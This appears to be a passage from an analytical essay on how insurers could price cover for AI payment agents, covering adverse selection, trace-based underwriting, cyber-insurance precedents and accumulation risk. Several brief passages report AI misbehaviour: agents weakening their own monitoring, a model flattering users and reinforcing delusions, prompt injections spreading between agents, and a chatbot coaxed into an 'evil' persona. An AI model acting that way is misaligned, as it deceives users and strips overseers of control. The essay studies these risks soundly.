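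The method suits payments better than legal advice, because most companies know roughly what their clerks used to lose. If clerks lost one payment per 100,000, the agent made mistakes about as often, and the carrier chose a factor of 2, the prior would be one loss per 50,000 payments. The method's main weakness is that the factor is a guess, and here it doubles the price. The method also assumes that similar error rates lead to similar losses, but an agent may fall for the same trick forty times in an afternoon, while a clerk who has been fooled once will probably be more careful.

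### What a deductible and a limit change

The premiums in the table are for policies that pay every loss in full. Suppose instead that both policies have a deductible of $10,000 per loss and a limit of $250,000 per loss. If each of the controlled company's losses is exactly $20,000, the carrier pays $10,000 of each, and the premium halves to about $36,000. In practice it would fall by less, because inspecting the agent costs the same whatever the deductible.

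To work out the new price for the opaque company, the carrier has to know both the average loss of $60,000 and how the losses vary around it, as two invented patterns show.

| Pattern of the opaque company's four losses a year | Average loss | Carrier expects to pay | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss costs $60,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 | About $357,000 |
| Nine in ten cost $10,000, one in ten costs $510,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | About $179,000 |

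In the second pattern, the deductible removes all the small losses and the limit cuts the carrier's share of each large one to $250,000. The premium is therefore lower, but the company must pay the other $260,000 of each large loss. A carrier that assumed the wrong pattern could charge twice or half the right price, even if it estimated the average perfectly.

### When the loss rate is wrong by a factor of ten

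An estimate for a new technology can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Nuclear insurers, whose accuracy Trout and colleagues admire, estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000, which proved far too low.

If the controlled agent actually loses one payment in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the company will have 20 losses a year, costing $400,000, and the right premium is about $714,000. The carrier charged $71,000 and has $50,000 of that available for claims, so it loses $350,000 in an average year. If the true rate is one in a million, the right premium is about $7,000, and a well-informed company will refuse to pay $71,000.

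The carrier would notice the first error quickly. At 20 losses a year, it would receive about five claims in the first three months, when it had expected one every six months. It could then raise the price at renewal or stop selling the policy.

Errors in estimating rare, large losses take longer to show. In the second pattern above, the opaque company has a $510,000 loss once every two and a half years on average, and about two years in three pass without one. In a year without one, it would have between three and four losses of $10,000, or about $36,000 in total. That is less than the controlled company's expected loss of $40,000, so a carrier that looked only at last year's claims could conclude that the opaque agent was safer.

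### Discounts that count a control twice

Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward good safeguards with lower premiums, and cite two precedents. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

Suppose a carrier takes 25% off the controlled company's premium because the bank enforces its cap and staff review large payments. The premium falls from $71,000 to about $54,000, which leaves $37,500 for claims. But the company lost two payments last year with both controls already in place, so its expected loss is still $40,000. The carrier has counted the controls twice, and the discount removes the whole accumulation loading and leaves the carrier $2,500 short of the expected loss.

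The loss rate an insurer starts from will usually come from a mix of companies with and without a given control, so it already reflects part of the control's effect. If a control halves losses and half of the group already uses it, the group's average loss rate is three-quarters of the rate without the control. A company that has the control should therefore pay a third less than the average price, rather than half, and one that lacks it should pay a third more.

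The schematic formula makes double counting easy. A performance evaluation tests an agent with its filters, instructions and limits in place, so the measured failure rate already reflects them. If the underwriter then lowers the system specification term because the agent has good filters, the company gets credit for them twice. That term should cover only what the test left out, such as how quickly staff can stop the agent. The sector term can also double count if the insurer estimated severity from losses in that sector.

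### Payments, tokens or revenue

Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, because a firm that occasionally runs one internal AI summariser may have the same revenue as a firm with AI agents throughout its business. They prefer to measure how much a company uses AI, for example by counting the requests it sends to a model. Model providers could report this count automatically, much as devices in commercial vehicles report driving data to motor insurers.

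Pricing on revenue can give a very different premium from pricing on the number of payments. Two companies might each have $100 million of revenue and equally well-controlled payment agents, but one makes 200,000 payments a year through its agent and the other makes 2,000. At the controlled company's rate of about 36 cents per payment, they should pay about $71,000 and $700. An insurer that priced on revenue and charged both the average would ask each for about $36,000. The light user would do better to leave, and the insurer would be left with the heavy user paying about half the premium it should.

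Usage also changes during the policy year. Companies' spending on the most advanced AI models grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If the controlled company's agent took over payments for two subsidiaries and went from 200,000 payments to 600,000, its expected loss would rise from $40,000 to $120,000, but a fixed premium would stay at $71,000. Workers' compensation insurers have long charged an estimated premium at the start of the policy and adjusted it after auditing the year's payroll. A carrier could do the same for an AI agent by auditing the number of payments it made.

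Tokens, the small units of text for which model providers charge, are an easy measure of usage to count, but they track risk poorly. Trout and colleagues note that models which reason at length before answering can use orders of magnitude more tokens for little gain. A company that switched to such a model could use ten times as many tokens to pay the same invoices. Adding a second agent to check the first would probably reduce losses, but it would also use more tokens and so raise a premium based on them.

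Revenue has some advantages as a basis for the premium, because auditors check it, every applicant knows it, and it doesn't depend on which AI provider the company uses. A usage report from one provider would miss any agent that runs on another provider's model or on the company's own computers. Revenue may also be a fair guide to third-party liability, since people who sue a large company tend to ask for more. For first-party payment losses, though, the number of payments is clearly better, and the company's bank can confirm it. Coding agents have no equally obvious unit, because one command can delete a database while a thousand others only read files.

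### How sellers price AI cover now

Sellers of AI insurance have not settled on a method, and the several that Joerg Proeve describes in Insurance Thought Leadership have little in common. Munich Re's aiSure works like a performance warranty, which pays if a model's accuracy drifts below an agreed threshold or its outputs become discriminatory. The insurer therefore has to estimate the chance that a measured score crosses a threshold, which is a narrower task than estimating what an agent's mistakes will cost.

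Armilla has done more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. In a white paper promoting its services, Armilla says it combines these evaluations with a database of AI lawsuits so it can consider both a system's weaknesses and trends in liability. AIUC relies on its certification process, which includes thousands of simulated attacks.

Testudo starts from data on lawsuits. According to Reinsurance News, its platform also tracks regulation and incidents. Its policy covers claims that outsiders bring over AI-generated output, and FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* puts the limit at $9.25 million per policyholder. Lawsuits are relevant evidence for that kind of cover, although Proeve considers the dataset thin. They would be of almost no use for pricing the risk that a company's own AI agent sends a payment to a fraudster.

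Most insurers use none of these methods. Technology companies can buy standard errors and omissions cover with an AI endorsement from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox. Proeve says the price depends on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, the same factors that would apply to a payroll software company. In July 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell added AI factors to its existing cyber ratings.

| Method | Seller | Main evidence | Use for the payment agent |
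|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Munich Re | Measured accuracy over time | Good for error rates, if the parties can agree on a threshold |
| Evaluation | Armilla | Tests of the system | Good for frequency; the cost of each loss must come from elsewhere |
| Certification | AIUC | Audit and simulated attacks | Useful for selection; the certificate itself gives no loss rate |
| Litigation data | Testudo | Lawsuits, regulation, incidents | Poor for lost payments, better for leaked supplier data |
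| Company size | Vouch, Hartford, Hiscox | Revenue, headcount, industry, claims | Gives both payment agents the same price |

These descriptions come mostly from Proeve and the sellers, and none includes an actual rate. An insurer may well combine several methods privately.

Cyber insurers began with similar methods. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examines the policies and pricing rules that carriers filed with US state regulators. Some carriers charged a flat rate. Others started with a base rate that depended on the applicant's revenue or assets, then multiplied it by factors for industry, deductible and limit. The more sophisticated ones also adjusted the price for the applicant's security controls, but a company's size generally affected the price more than its security did. Carriers without enough claims data of their own borrowed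 rates from competitors or from other kinds of insurance.

The cyber insurance market grew even though insurers had little claims data at first. Zhu notes that they relied on scenarios, catastrophe models and reinsurance, and expects cover for AI agents to develop in the same way. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also expect this, and think worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

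The cyber insurance market grew even though its early prices were wrong, and premiums rose abruptly when ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could have softened the shock by demanding better security sooner. An insurer that prices AI cover on revenue today can prepare for a similar correction by recording each policyholder's payment volume, model version and losses from the first policy, even if it doesn't yet use these data to set the premium.

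## Whether controlled deployments can be told apart from opaque, high-autonomy ones

An insurer that sets premiums by revenue may charge two companies the same amount even though the controlled company's expected loss is $40,000 a year and the opaque company's is $240,000. An insurer that cannot tell the two kinds of deployment apart is exposed to adverse selection and may end up covering only the opaque kind.

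### One price for two kinds of company

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied a market in which buyers know their own risk and insurers do not. They showed that competing insurers cannot keep selling everyone the same policy. A rival can always attract only the safe buyers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, leaving the original insurer with the riskier ones.

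If half of all applicants resemble the controlled company and half the opaque one, a common price has to be $140,000 before expenses and profit. If controlled companies will pay at most $52,000, which is 30% more than their expected loss, they go without insurance. The carrier then insures only opaque companies, which cost it $240,000 each.

A carrier can assess applicants and offer a lower price to those that pass. Suppose 100 controlled and 100 opaque companies apply, and 90 of the controlled companies and 20 of the opaque ones pass. Those 110 companies cost the carrier $8.4 million a year, or about $76,000 each, which is still high enough that the controlled companies leave. To keep them, the carrier has to cut the false-pass rate, the share of opaque companies that pass, from 20% to below about 6%.

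That threshold depends heavily on who applies.

| Share of applicants that are opaque | Highest false-pass rate that keeps controlled companies |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 1.4% |

The assessment with 20% false passes would work in the first of these markets and fail in the other two. A carrier doesn't fully control which market it is in, because a reputation for lenient assessments attracts opaque companies. But it can raise the pass mark. If only 60% of controlled and 2% of opaque companies pass, those that pass cost about $46,000 each and the controlled ones stay, but the carrier has turned away 40 of every 100 controlled companies.

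Rothschild and Stiglitz describe another solution, in which buyers sort themselves by the policy they choose. The carrier offers full cover at $240,000 and a partial policy priced for the controlled company. The partial policy has to cover little enough that the opaque company still prefers full cover. Suppose the opaque company would pay up to $312,000 for full cover, so it gains $72,000 by buying it at $240,000. Under the partial policy, each percentage point of cover costs $400 and is worth $2,400 in expected claims to the opaque company. At 36% cover, it would gain the same $72,000 by posing as a controlled company. The partial policy therefore has to pay less than 36% of each loss. The controlled company has to bear the rest itself only because opaque companies exist.

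This solution assumes that buyers know their own risk, which is doubtful here. An opaque company with incomplete logs may sincerely believe that its agent is safe and choose the thin policy. The insurer would then lose up to $72,000 a year on that policy.

The 1976 model also implies that no stable set of policies exists for some mixes of buyers. *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) finds that one always exists if insurers and buyers can choose what to disclose. With two kinds of buyer, everyone shares one policy and the riskier buyers add extra cover at their own price. A common price can therefore last, but probably not in this example, because controlled companies would pay three and a half times their own expected cost for every dollar of shared cover.

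### Pricing an agent by its trace

The most detailed proposal for telling deployments apart is "trace-economic underwriting", which Binyan Xu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University set out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They would price an episode, made up of one customer, one task and the trace the agent leaves while doing it, because the same command can be harmless in a test database and ruinous in a bank's live system.

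Ordinary software, and not a language model, first sorts each action in the trace into a class such as read, write, message, financial or delete. It then scores the action on five dimensions:

- Irreversibility (α) runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. A committed payment gets 0.9.
- Blast radius (β) reflects how many files, records or outside parties the action can affect.
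- Uncertainty (γ) reflects how unsure the agent is, ideally measured by running the same step several times and checking whether the agent chooses the same action.
- Timing (δ) depends on where in the run the action comes.
- Attribution (ε) reflects how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

The score of a single action is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the weights w depend on the type of work. For financial tasks, attribution gets half the weight, because so much depends on proving a claim. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that only reads always scores zero.

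The score R for the whole run is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions. This prevents a hundred harmless steps from hiding one dangerous one. A second formula, p = σ(6R − 3), turns R into a probability of loss. The expected claim is then

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the cost of the loss, D the deductible, C the limit and ρ the share of each loss that the customer keeps. The term v is the average attribution score, so the carrier expects to pay less when the logs prove less. Finally, the premium is

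P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

CVaR₉₅ is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. θ is an ordinary loading, 5% in the study, and λ sets how much the carrier charges for the worst cases.

In the study's worked example, a coding agent repairs software that reads dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check things and score zero. The repair scores 0.081 and the database update 0.621, which gives an R of 0.290 and a 22% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium, including $50 for administration, is $12,324.

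That price is sensitive to how the score is calculated. The example uses only the worst action for the 40% part of the score, but the riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, which average 0.351. Using that average lowers the chance of loss to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. A carrier would need to specify such details in the contract, since customers would notice them.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

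Two mathematical results support the method. Proposition 1 gives the most a carrier can gain from looking at customers and traces as well as products:

reduction in squared pricing error = E[Var(E[Y | Z] | X)]

Y is the cost of claims, X is the product, and Z adds the customer and the trace. The gain equals the variation in true expected cost among customers who use the same product. If the two payment agents run on the same model and the carrier knows nothing else, it charges $140,000 for each and is wrong by $100,000 each time. Better information could remove that error. If every customer of a product had the same expected cost, the trace would not improve the estimate. The proposition is an identity that holds for any kind of information, so it can't show that traces contain information that helps predict a customer's cost.

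Theorem 1 concerns how much data a carrier needs before the gain outweighs the errors it makes in estimating it. With the features of a trace scaled to a standard size, the number of episodes has to grow roughly in proportion to

B⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

where B is the largest possible claim, d is the number of features and Δ is the gain from Proposition 1. A defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable traces, puts a ceiling on d. A general-purpose agent has no natural ceiling, so Xu and colleagues conclude that carriers cannot insure it by this method.

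The number of observations needed, though finite, can still be very large. Suppose each observation is one company's policy year, the largest claim is $1 million, and costs differ as they do between the two payment agents. B⁴ ÷ Δ² is then 10,000, so 20 features would require roughly 200,000 company-years, ignoring a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This is a worst-case bound, and a real insurer could well need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that a market of a few hundred policies is enough. It also assumes that episodes are independent and come from an unchanging process, and an upgrade to the agent's model would change that process.

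Software can compress any behaviour into a fixed number of features, so the theorem doesn't prove that general-purpose agents are impossible to price. Xu and colleagues accept this, but object that without a stated role, a claims adjuster cannot check why a run was placed in one price band rather than another, and the customer cannot know which activities the premium covers. This practical argument for a defined role seems stronger than the theorem. It favours the controlled payment agent, which only pays approved invoices, over one whose task is to "support the finance team".

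### How much of the result is built in

In 25,000 simulated episodes, trace-based prices missed the correct price by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a single price for each product. When simulated buyers could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the single price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial deployments that remained.

Most of that accuracy comes from the design of the simulation. The program draws a hidden probability of failure for each episode and generates most of the trace's risk scores from it, with a little random noise. It defines the correct price as the same probability multiplied by the average cost of a loss for that task. A formula applied to the trace is therefore estimating a number that the program used to generate the trace. In the simulation, the rank correlation between the estimated and true probabilities is 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect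 ranking.

The comparison also favours trace-based pricing, because a single price per product is a weak baseline. The study puts the expected claim at $75,200 for an episode of financial work and about $300 for an episode of document work. Insurers could probably remove a large part of the $17,700 error without traces, just by asking on the application form what the agent does.

Real traces give a much weaker signal. Xu and colleagues tested whether scores could predict failure in 5,000 runs by coding agents. They report the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

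| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls | 0.676 |
| Simple model trained on which tools the agent used | 0.658 |
| Trace-risk model with two fitted parameters | 0.637 |
| Run score R alone | 0.548 |

The study's model has a slightly lower AUC than the neural network, which is a fair trade for a model that a customer or claims adjuster can inspect. But fitting two parameters that stretch and shift a score cannot have raised the AUC from 0.548 to 0.637, as the table shows, because AUC depends only on the ranking, which those parameters leave unchanged. The better model presumably uses something besides R, and the study does not explain what.

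An AUC of 0.637 is far below what the false-pass calculation requires. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that passes 90% of successful runs also passes about 78% of failed ones. The neural network would pass about 74% of failed runs. To pass 90% of good risks and fewer than 6% of bad ones, a carrier would need an AUC of roughly 0.98. However, carriers would judge a company by thousands of runs, and averaging the scores can turn a weak signal into a strong one, as long as riskier companies produce higher scores.

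That condition may not hold for payments. The score measures what kind of action the agent took, not whether the action was right. A correct payment and a misdirected one are both committed financial transactions, so they would get nearly the same score. The default formula also never gives a probability of loss below 4.7%, even for a run that only reads files. Applied to each of the controlled company's 200,000 payments a year, that minimum would imply almost 9,500 losses, but the company has two. The paper expects carriers to refit the formula on a small set of labelled traces, but at one loss per 100,000 payments, a small set would contain no losses.

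Experts reviewed the dollar labels on 300 real traces and left 295 unchanged, but the final reviewer started from suggested labels, which makes agreement easier. The experts also marked the reasoning behind the loss as fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. According to the paper, the review does not confirm the size of the losses.

In the study's analysis of 1,000 real coding traces, intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,069, with interventions in 18.8% of runs. Intervening based on a fixed list of dangerous tools left that average at $5,018, with interventions in 25.7% of runs. The traces are real, but rules set by the researchers determine both the losses and the share of each loss that an intervention prevents. Nobody reran the agents with reviewers in place, so the ranking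 of the two methods is more informative than the 72% reduction.

A good estimate of risk was not enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. When the pricing formula did not charge for the worst outcomes, premiums covered claims and administration in only 1.7% of simulated periods. Adding that charge raised the share to 23.8% with its weight, λ, at 0.3 and to 79.8% with λ at 1, but fewer buyers took the policy as the price rose.

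Insurers could test the method properly by recording trace scores before any loss and comparing them with later claims. Companies with high scores would have to make more claims than others doing the same task with similar sums, since otherwise the score may only be measuring the task. The claims would also have to cost about what the rules predict. The pattern would still have to hold once policyholders know how the score works, because a company could split one dangerous run into several that each look harmless.

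### Which cyber controls predicted claims

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has already run a similar test in cyber insurance, using questionnaires instead of the traces that Xu and colleagues use. Its study *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the study divided the claim rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a result above 1 means that companies with the control had a lower claim rate.

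| Control the company said it had | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces security settings and restores them (hardening) | 5.58 |
| Management of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on individual devices | 2.23 |
| Fixes for high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote login | 1.25 |
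| Multi-factor authentication for administrators | 0.85 |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote login, administrators and critical data | 1.44 |

Most insurers had named endpoint detection, multi-factor authentication and privileged access management as the most important controls, but hardening proved far more important than any of them. The experts had chosen sensible controls but ranked them badly. Insurers choosing controls for AI agents today have no claims data to correct their rankings.

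The 5.58 ratio for hardening is less useful for pricing than it looks. Since 96% of companies said they had hardening, the ratio depends on the insurance claims of the other 4%. If it is right, a company with hardening should pay only 15% less than the average premium, while a company without it should pay nearly five times the average. Asking about a control that almost every company has can identify a few very bad risks, but it is nearly useless for sorting the rest. Insurers also can't multiply the ratios for different controls together, because the analysts looked at each control separately and companies that have one tend to have others.

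The ratio of 0.85 does not mean that authentication for administrators causes claims. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple correlations can make better security look harmful. Large companies, for instance, may attract more attacks and also spend more on protection. The same could happen with payment agents, since a company that checks payments carefully finds more wrong ones and so may claim more often.

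False answers could also explain why multi-factor authentication did so poorly. Suppose that, when set up properly, it cuts a company's chance of a claim from 4% to 1%, a ratio of 4. If half of those who answer "yes" have not set it up properly, as Joerg Proeve roughly estimates, the "yes" group's average chance is 2.5% and the ratio falls to 1.6. A bad questionnaire therefore lets in risky applicants and also hides which controls work.

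Insurers relied on such questionnaires for years. Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues examined 24 forms from British and American insurers in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, and describe the typical form as a self-assessed questionnaire. An insurer can check the answers after a loss instead of before the sale, and *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models when that is worth the cost. Its figures suggest that the threat of an audit may do little to deter lying. An information firm had about a 1.5% chance of a data breach each year, at a median cost of $170,000. Even if the insurer audited every claim and refused to pay every firm that had lied, a false answer would cost the firm about $2,550 a year on average. A firm that cares only about averages would therefore profit from lying to get any larger discount.

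The threat is stronger for payment agents because losses are more frequent. The opaque company could save $200,000 a year in premium before loadings by passing itself off as controlled, but it would put $240,000 of expected claims at risk. It would lose money by lying if the carrier checked more than about 83% of its claims. That is a high rate, but the company has only four claims a year.

By 2025, most companies had the controls that insurers ask about, so how well a company used a control became more informative than whether it had one. Between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 reports, the share with a target date for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links each additional 25% of computers with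 endpoint detection to a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Companies whose multi-factor authentication resists phishing had a 9% lower likelihood than those with weaker versions. These differences are modest compared with the sixfold gap between the two payment agents, and Marsh sells advice on such controls.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, compared studies of many security controls. Reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach was consistently the most effective, followed by promptly fixing known flaws. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer that scans its customers for exposed systems, so the result suits the company's business. But it broadly agrees with Marsh's finding on hardening, and both findings support controls that limit what an attacker can use and that software applies automatically. The nearest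 equivalents for a payment agent are narrow permissions and a cap that the bank enforces. An underwriter could reasonably start with those two and ask what share of payments is subject to the cap.

### Ranking deployments and pricing them

An insurer can tell that one kind of deployment is riskier than another long before it has enough claims to price either. Suppose opaque payment agents have twice as many losses as controlled ones. If losses are independent, about 65 claims across both groups give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Eleven companies of each kind would produce that many in a year. Measuring one group's loss rate to within 5% takes more than 1,000 claims, and the insurer would still have to estimate how much each loss costs.

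Insurers can probably already tell the extremes apart. An underwriter can check the bank's settings, a complete trace and a record of planted errors, and can easily recognise a company that has none of them. The cases in between are harder. One company may have excellent records of an agent with very broad powers, while another may have a narrow agent whose vendor keeps the logs. No claims data yet show which of these is worse.

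Test scores are also hard to compare across companies. Proeve, writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, contrasts them with the readings that trigger some weather policies. Anyone can check what a weather station recorded, but a model's measured hallucination rate depends on who tests it, which questions they use, which version they test and what kind of work it does. One tester might report 0.2% wrong payments at one company and another tester 0.3% at a second, but the order could easily reverse if the testers swapped companies. An insurer ranking applicants should therefore use the same tester and method for all of them.

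The facts behind a ranking can also change after the assessment. ABC News reported in October 2026 that AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a control that a company lists may stop working. If the bank enforces the payment agent's cap but the agent has permission to change its logging settings, the cap is safer from such changes than the logs.

Ranking applicants correctly by risk doesn't by itself prevent adverse selection. Suppose a carrier sorts every applicant correctly but guesses the prices, charging controlled companies $60,000 and opaque ones $150,000 before loadings. The controlled companies still leave, because they will pay at most $52,000, and the carrier loses $90,000 on each opaque company that accepts. To keep low-risk companies, a carrier has to get the price of its lowest band roughly right, which requires loss records from similar companies.

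Lockton's warning of November 2026, reported by Snape, implies that autonomous payments may need different prices from supervised ones. One reason is that AI incidents can unfold faster than a company's usual response, as Chubb notes in its guide for risk managers. This speed mainly affects the size of a loss. Suppose the payment agent makes 100 payments an hour and a fault misdirects 1% of them. At $500 per misdirected payment after recoveries, the fault costs $500 if staff notice within an hour and $20,000 if nobody notices for a 40-hour working week. A carrier could therefore base the price partly on how long a company takes to detect a fault, and measure that time with a drill.

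### Whether opacity should cost extra

A single surcharge for "opaque, high-autonomy" agents would treat two different problems as one, because high autonomy raises the expected loss, while opacity only prevents the insurer from estimating it.

One reason to charge more for opaque deployments is that a company's choice not to prove its risk suggests the risk is high. Suppose five companies have expected losses of $40,000, $90,000, $140,000, $190,000 and $240,000, and any of them can prove its figure by spending $20,000 on an assessment. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each the average of $140,000. The two safest companies save money by paying for the assessment, which raises the average of the other three to $190,000. The $140,000 company then gains by proving its figure too, and after that so does the $190,000 company. Only the riskiest company is left, so the insurer can fairly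 charge $240,000 to any company that doesn't provide an assessment.

If the assessment costs $60,000, the process stops earlier. The two safest companies still pay for it, but the other three stay silent, and the right premium for a silent company is $190,000. Proof costs the most for small companies and those whose vendor controls the logs, so a carrier should not treat their silence as an admission of high risk. Cheaper assessments would lower premiums for safe companies and make silence stronger evidence of risk.

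Uncertainty alone justifies a smaller surcharge than one might expect, because some of the errors cancel out across policies. Suppose the carrier believes that an opaque company's expected loss is equally likely to be $120,000 or $360,000. If the true figure varies independently from company to company, the errors largely cancel across 100 policies, and the typical error in the average falls from $120,000 to $12,000 per policy. But if the carrier has misjudged opaque agents as a class, it will misprice all 100 policies in the same direction and could be short by $12 million a year. The surcharge should cover this shared error, which selling more policies doesn't reduce.

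A surcharge can also drive out the opaque companies with lower expected losses. The three silent companies have an average expected loss of $190,000. The one with an expected loss of $140,000 would pay at most $182,000 if it too accepts a 30% margin, so it leaves when charged the average. The average for the other two is $215,000, which both will pay, so no more companies leave. If buyers accepted a margin of only 10%, the company with an expected loss of $190,000 would leave as well.

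In the pricing formula proposed by Xu and colleagues, poor logs lower the attribution score v, which reduces the expected claim and with it the premium. An opaque company could therefore get a cheaper policy than an otherwise identical company with good logs. The lower price makes sense, because a company that can't prove its losses will collect less, but the company may not realise how little cover it has bought. The saving also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A policyholder generally has to show that a loss falls within the cover, while the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. If an incomplete trace leaves it unclear whether an excluded cause was involved, the insurer may have to pay. Xu and colleagues suggest normal cover where logs directly show the harmful action. Where experts would have to reconstruct the cause, they suggest lower limits and having the customer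 bear a share of each loss.

A carrier could use the following scheme for payment agents. It considers authority and evidence separately, in line with Zhu's view that delegated authority should directly affect the price.

| | Carrier can verify the safeguards | Carrier cannot verify them |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | Price from the company's own tests and losses | Price from the average for similar unverified agents, with a modest limit |
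| Wide authority | Higher price, based on the largest loss the agent could cause | Low limit and a large share of each loss for the company, or no cover |

Refusing cover makes sense when no price works, either because any price high enough to cover claims drives away all but the worst applicants or because nobody could establish after a loss what the agent did. The second problem arises when an agent shares a login with human staff, since the company could blame the agent for an employee's mistake or theft. A policy limit caps the payout on such a claim but doesn't help the insurer decide whether to pay it.

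Cyber insurers have raised standards by refusing cover. After ransomware attacks increased from 2019, insurers were more likely to turn down a company that lacked any of 12 key controls, according to Marsh McLennan. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers could encourage carriers to require some AI standards as a minimum for cover. The cyber record is a reason to keep such a list short, since the controls experts favoured were not the best predictors. For a payment agent, a carrier could start by requiring a separate login, a complete trace and a cap that the bank enforces. The opaque company could meet all three within weeks, and a carrier that refused it for lacking them could tell it exactly what to change before applying again.

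## Losses that hit many policyholders at once

Accumulation risk is the risk that a single cause leads to claims from many policyholders at once. An insurer could receive thousands of claims in one week if the payment agents it covers all run on the same faulty model, even when it requires each agent to have a separate login, a complete trace and a cap that the bank enforces.

### How well-run companies fail together

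In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their computers. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses. CrowdStrike's software detects attacks on individual computers. Such software was one of the controls that cyber insurers most wanted their customers to have, so many of the companies hit by the crash had done what insurers recommend.

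A change to an AI model can spread in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Payment agents built on such a model might all accept suppliers' excuses for inflated invoices.

Outages are easier to notice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so a failure at one of them could stop agents at thousands of companies. If a payment agent stopped, the result would mostly be late payments, which usually cost less than wrong ones.

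Companies also share smaller components. Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, that could have exposed customer records and affected every agent built with it. A single attack could also affect many agents, since hidden text that works against one may work against others that use the same model. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent, though none has yet caused a major loss.

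Agents can also react to one another. In early 2023 users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts while searching the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. Payment agents could form a similar loop if each treated other companies' payments as evidence that a supplier was genuine.

Even without a technical fault, a single court ruling can make every company that uses AI agents liable for more than its insurer expected. Trout and colleagues note that unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

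Most of the AI examples are near misses or laboratory results. Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk from AI to be low or manageable for now, but expect that to change quickly as agents take on more important work.

### Dependence on three providers

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had over 80% of the market for business access to AI models through the providers' own interfaces. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as a share of "deployments", a broader category that includes models companies download and run on their own computers.

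A single fault would not necessarily hit 80% of companies, because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues say most application developers keep a backup with another provider. But an insurer with 10,000 customers could easily have several thousand that depend on one provider. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

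Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also damage many properties at once, but they can reduce their exposure by limiting how many houses they insure along one coast. Limiting coverage by location doesn't work for a faulty AI model, because it affects users wherever they are. Leung and colleagues add that model failures have no obvious severity scale like those for physical catastrophes, so insurers can't easily relate the size of the event to the size of the claims.

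### Why selling more policies stops helping

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for losses with a shared cause. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly loss on policy i is

Yᵢ = (1 − Z) × Aᵢ + Z × Bᵢ

Aᵢ is policy i's loss in an ordinary year, and Bᵢ is its loss in a year with a shared shock. Z is 1 if the shock happens, which has probability q, and 0 otherwise. Z is the same for every policy, so a shock changes every policy's loss from Aᵢ to Bᵢ in the same year.

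Suppose the losses are otherwise independent. With enough policies, the average loss in an ordinary year will be very close to its expected value, a. In a shock year it will be very close to a higher value, b. The average therefore has only two likely values, and its overall mean is a + q(b − a). A shock year is (1 − q)(b − a) above that mean, and an ordinary year is q(b − a) below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives the variance:

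q(1 − q)² (b − a)² + (1 − q)q² (b − a)² = q(1 − q)(b − a)²

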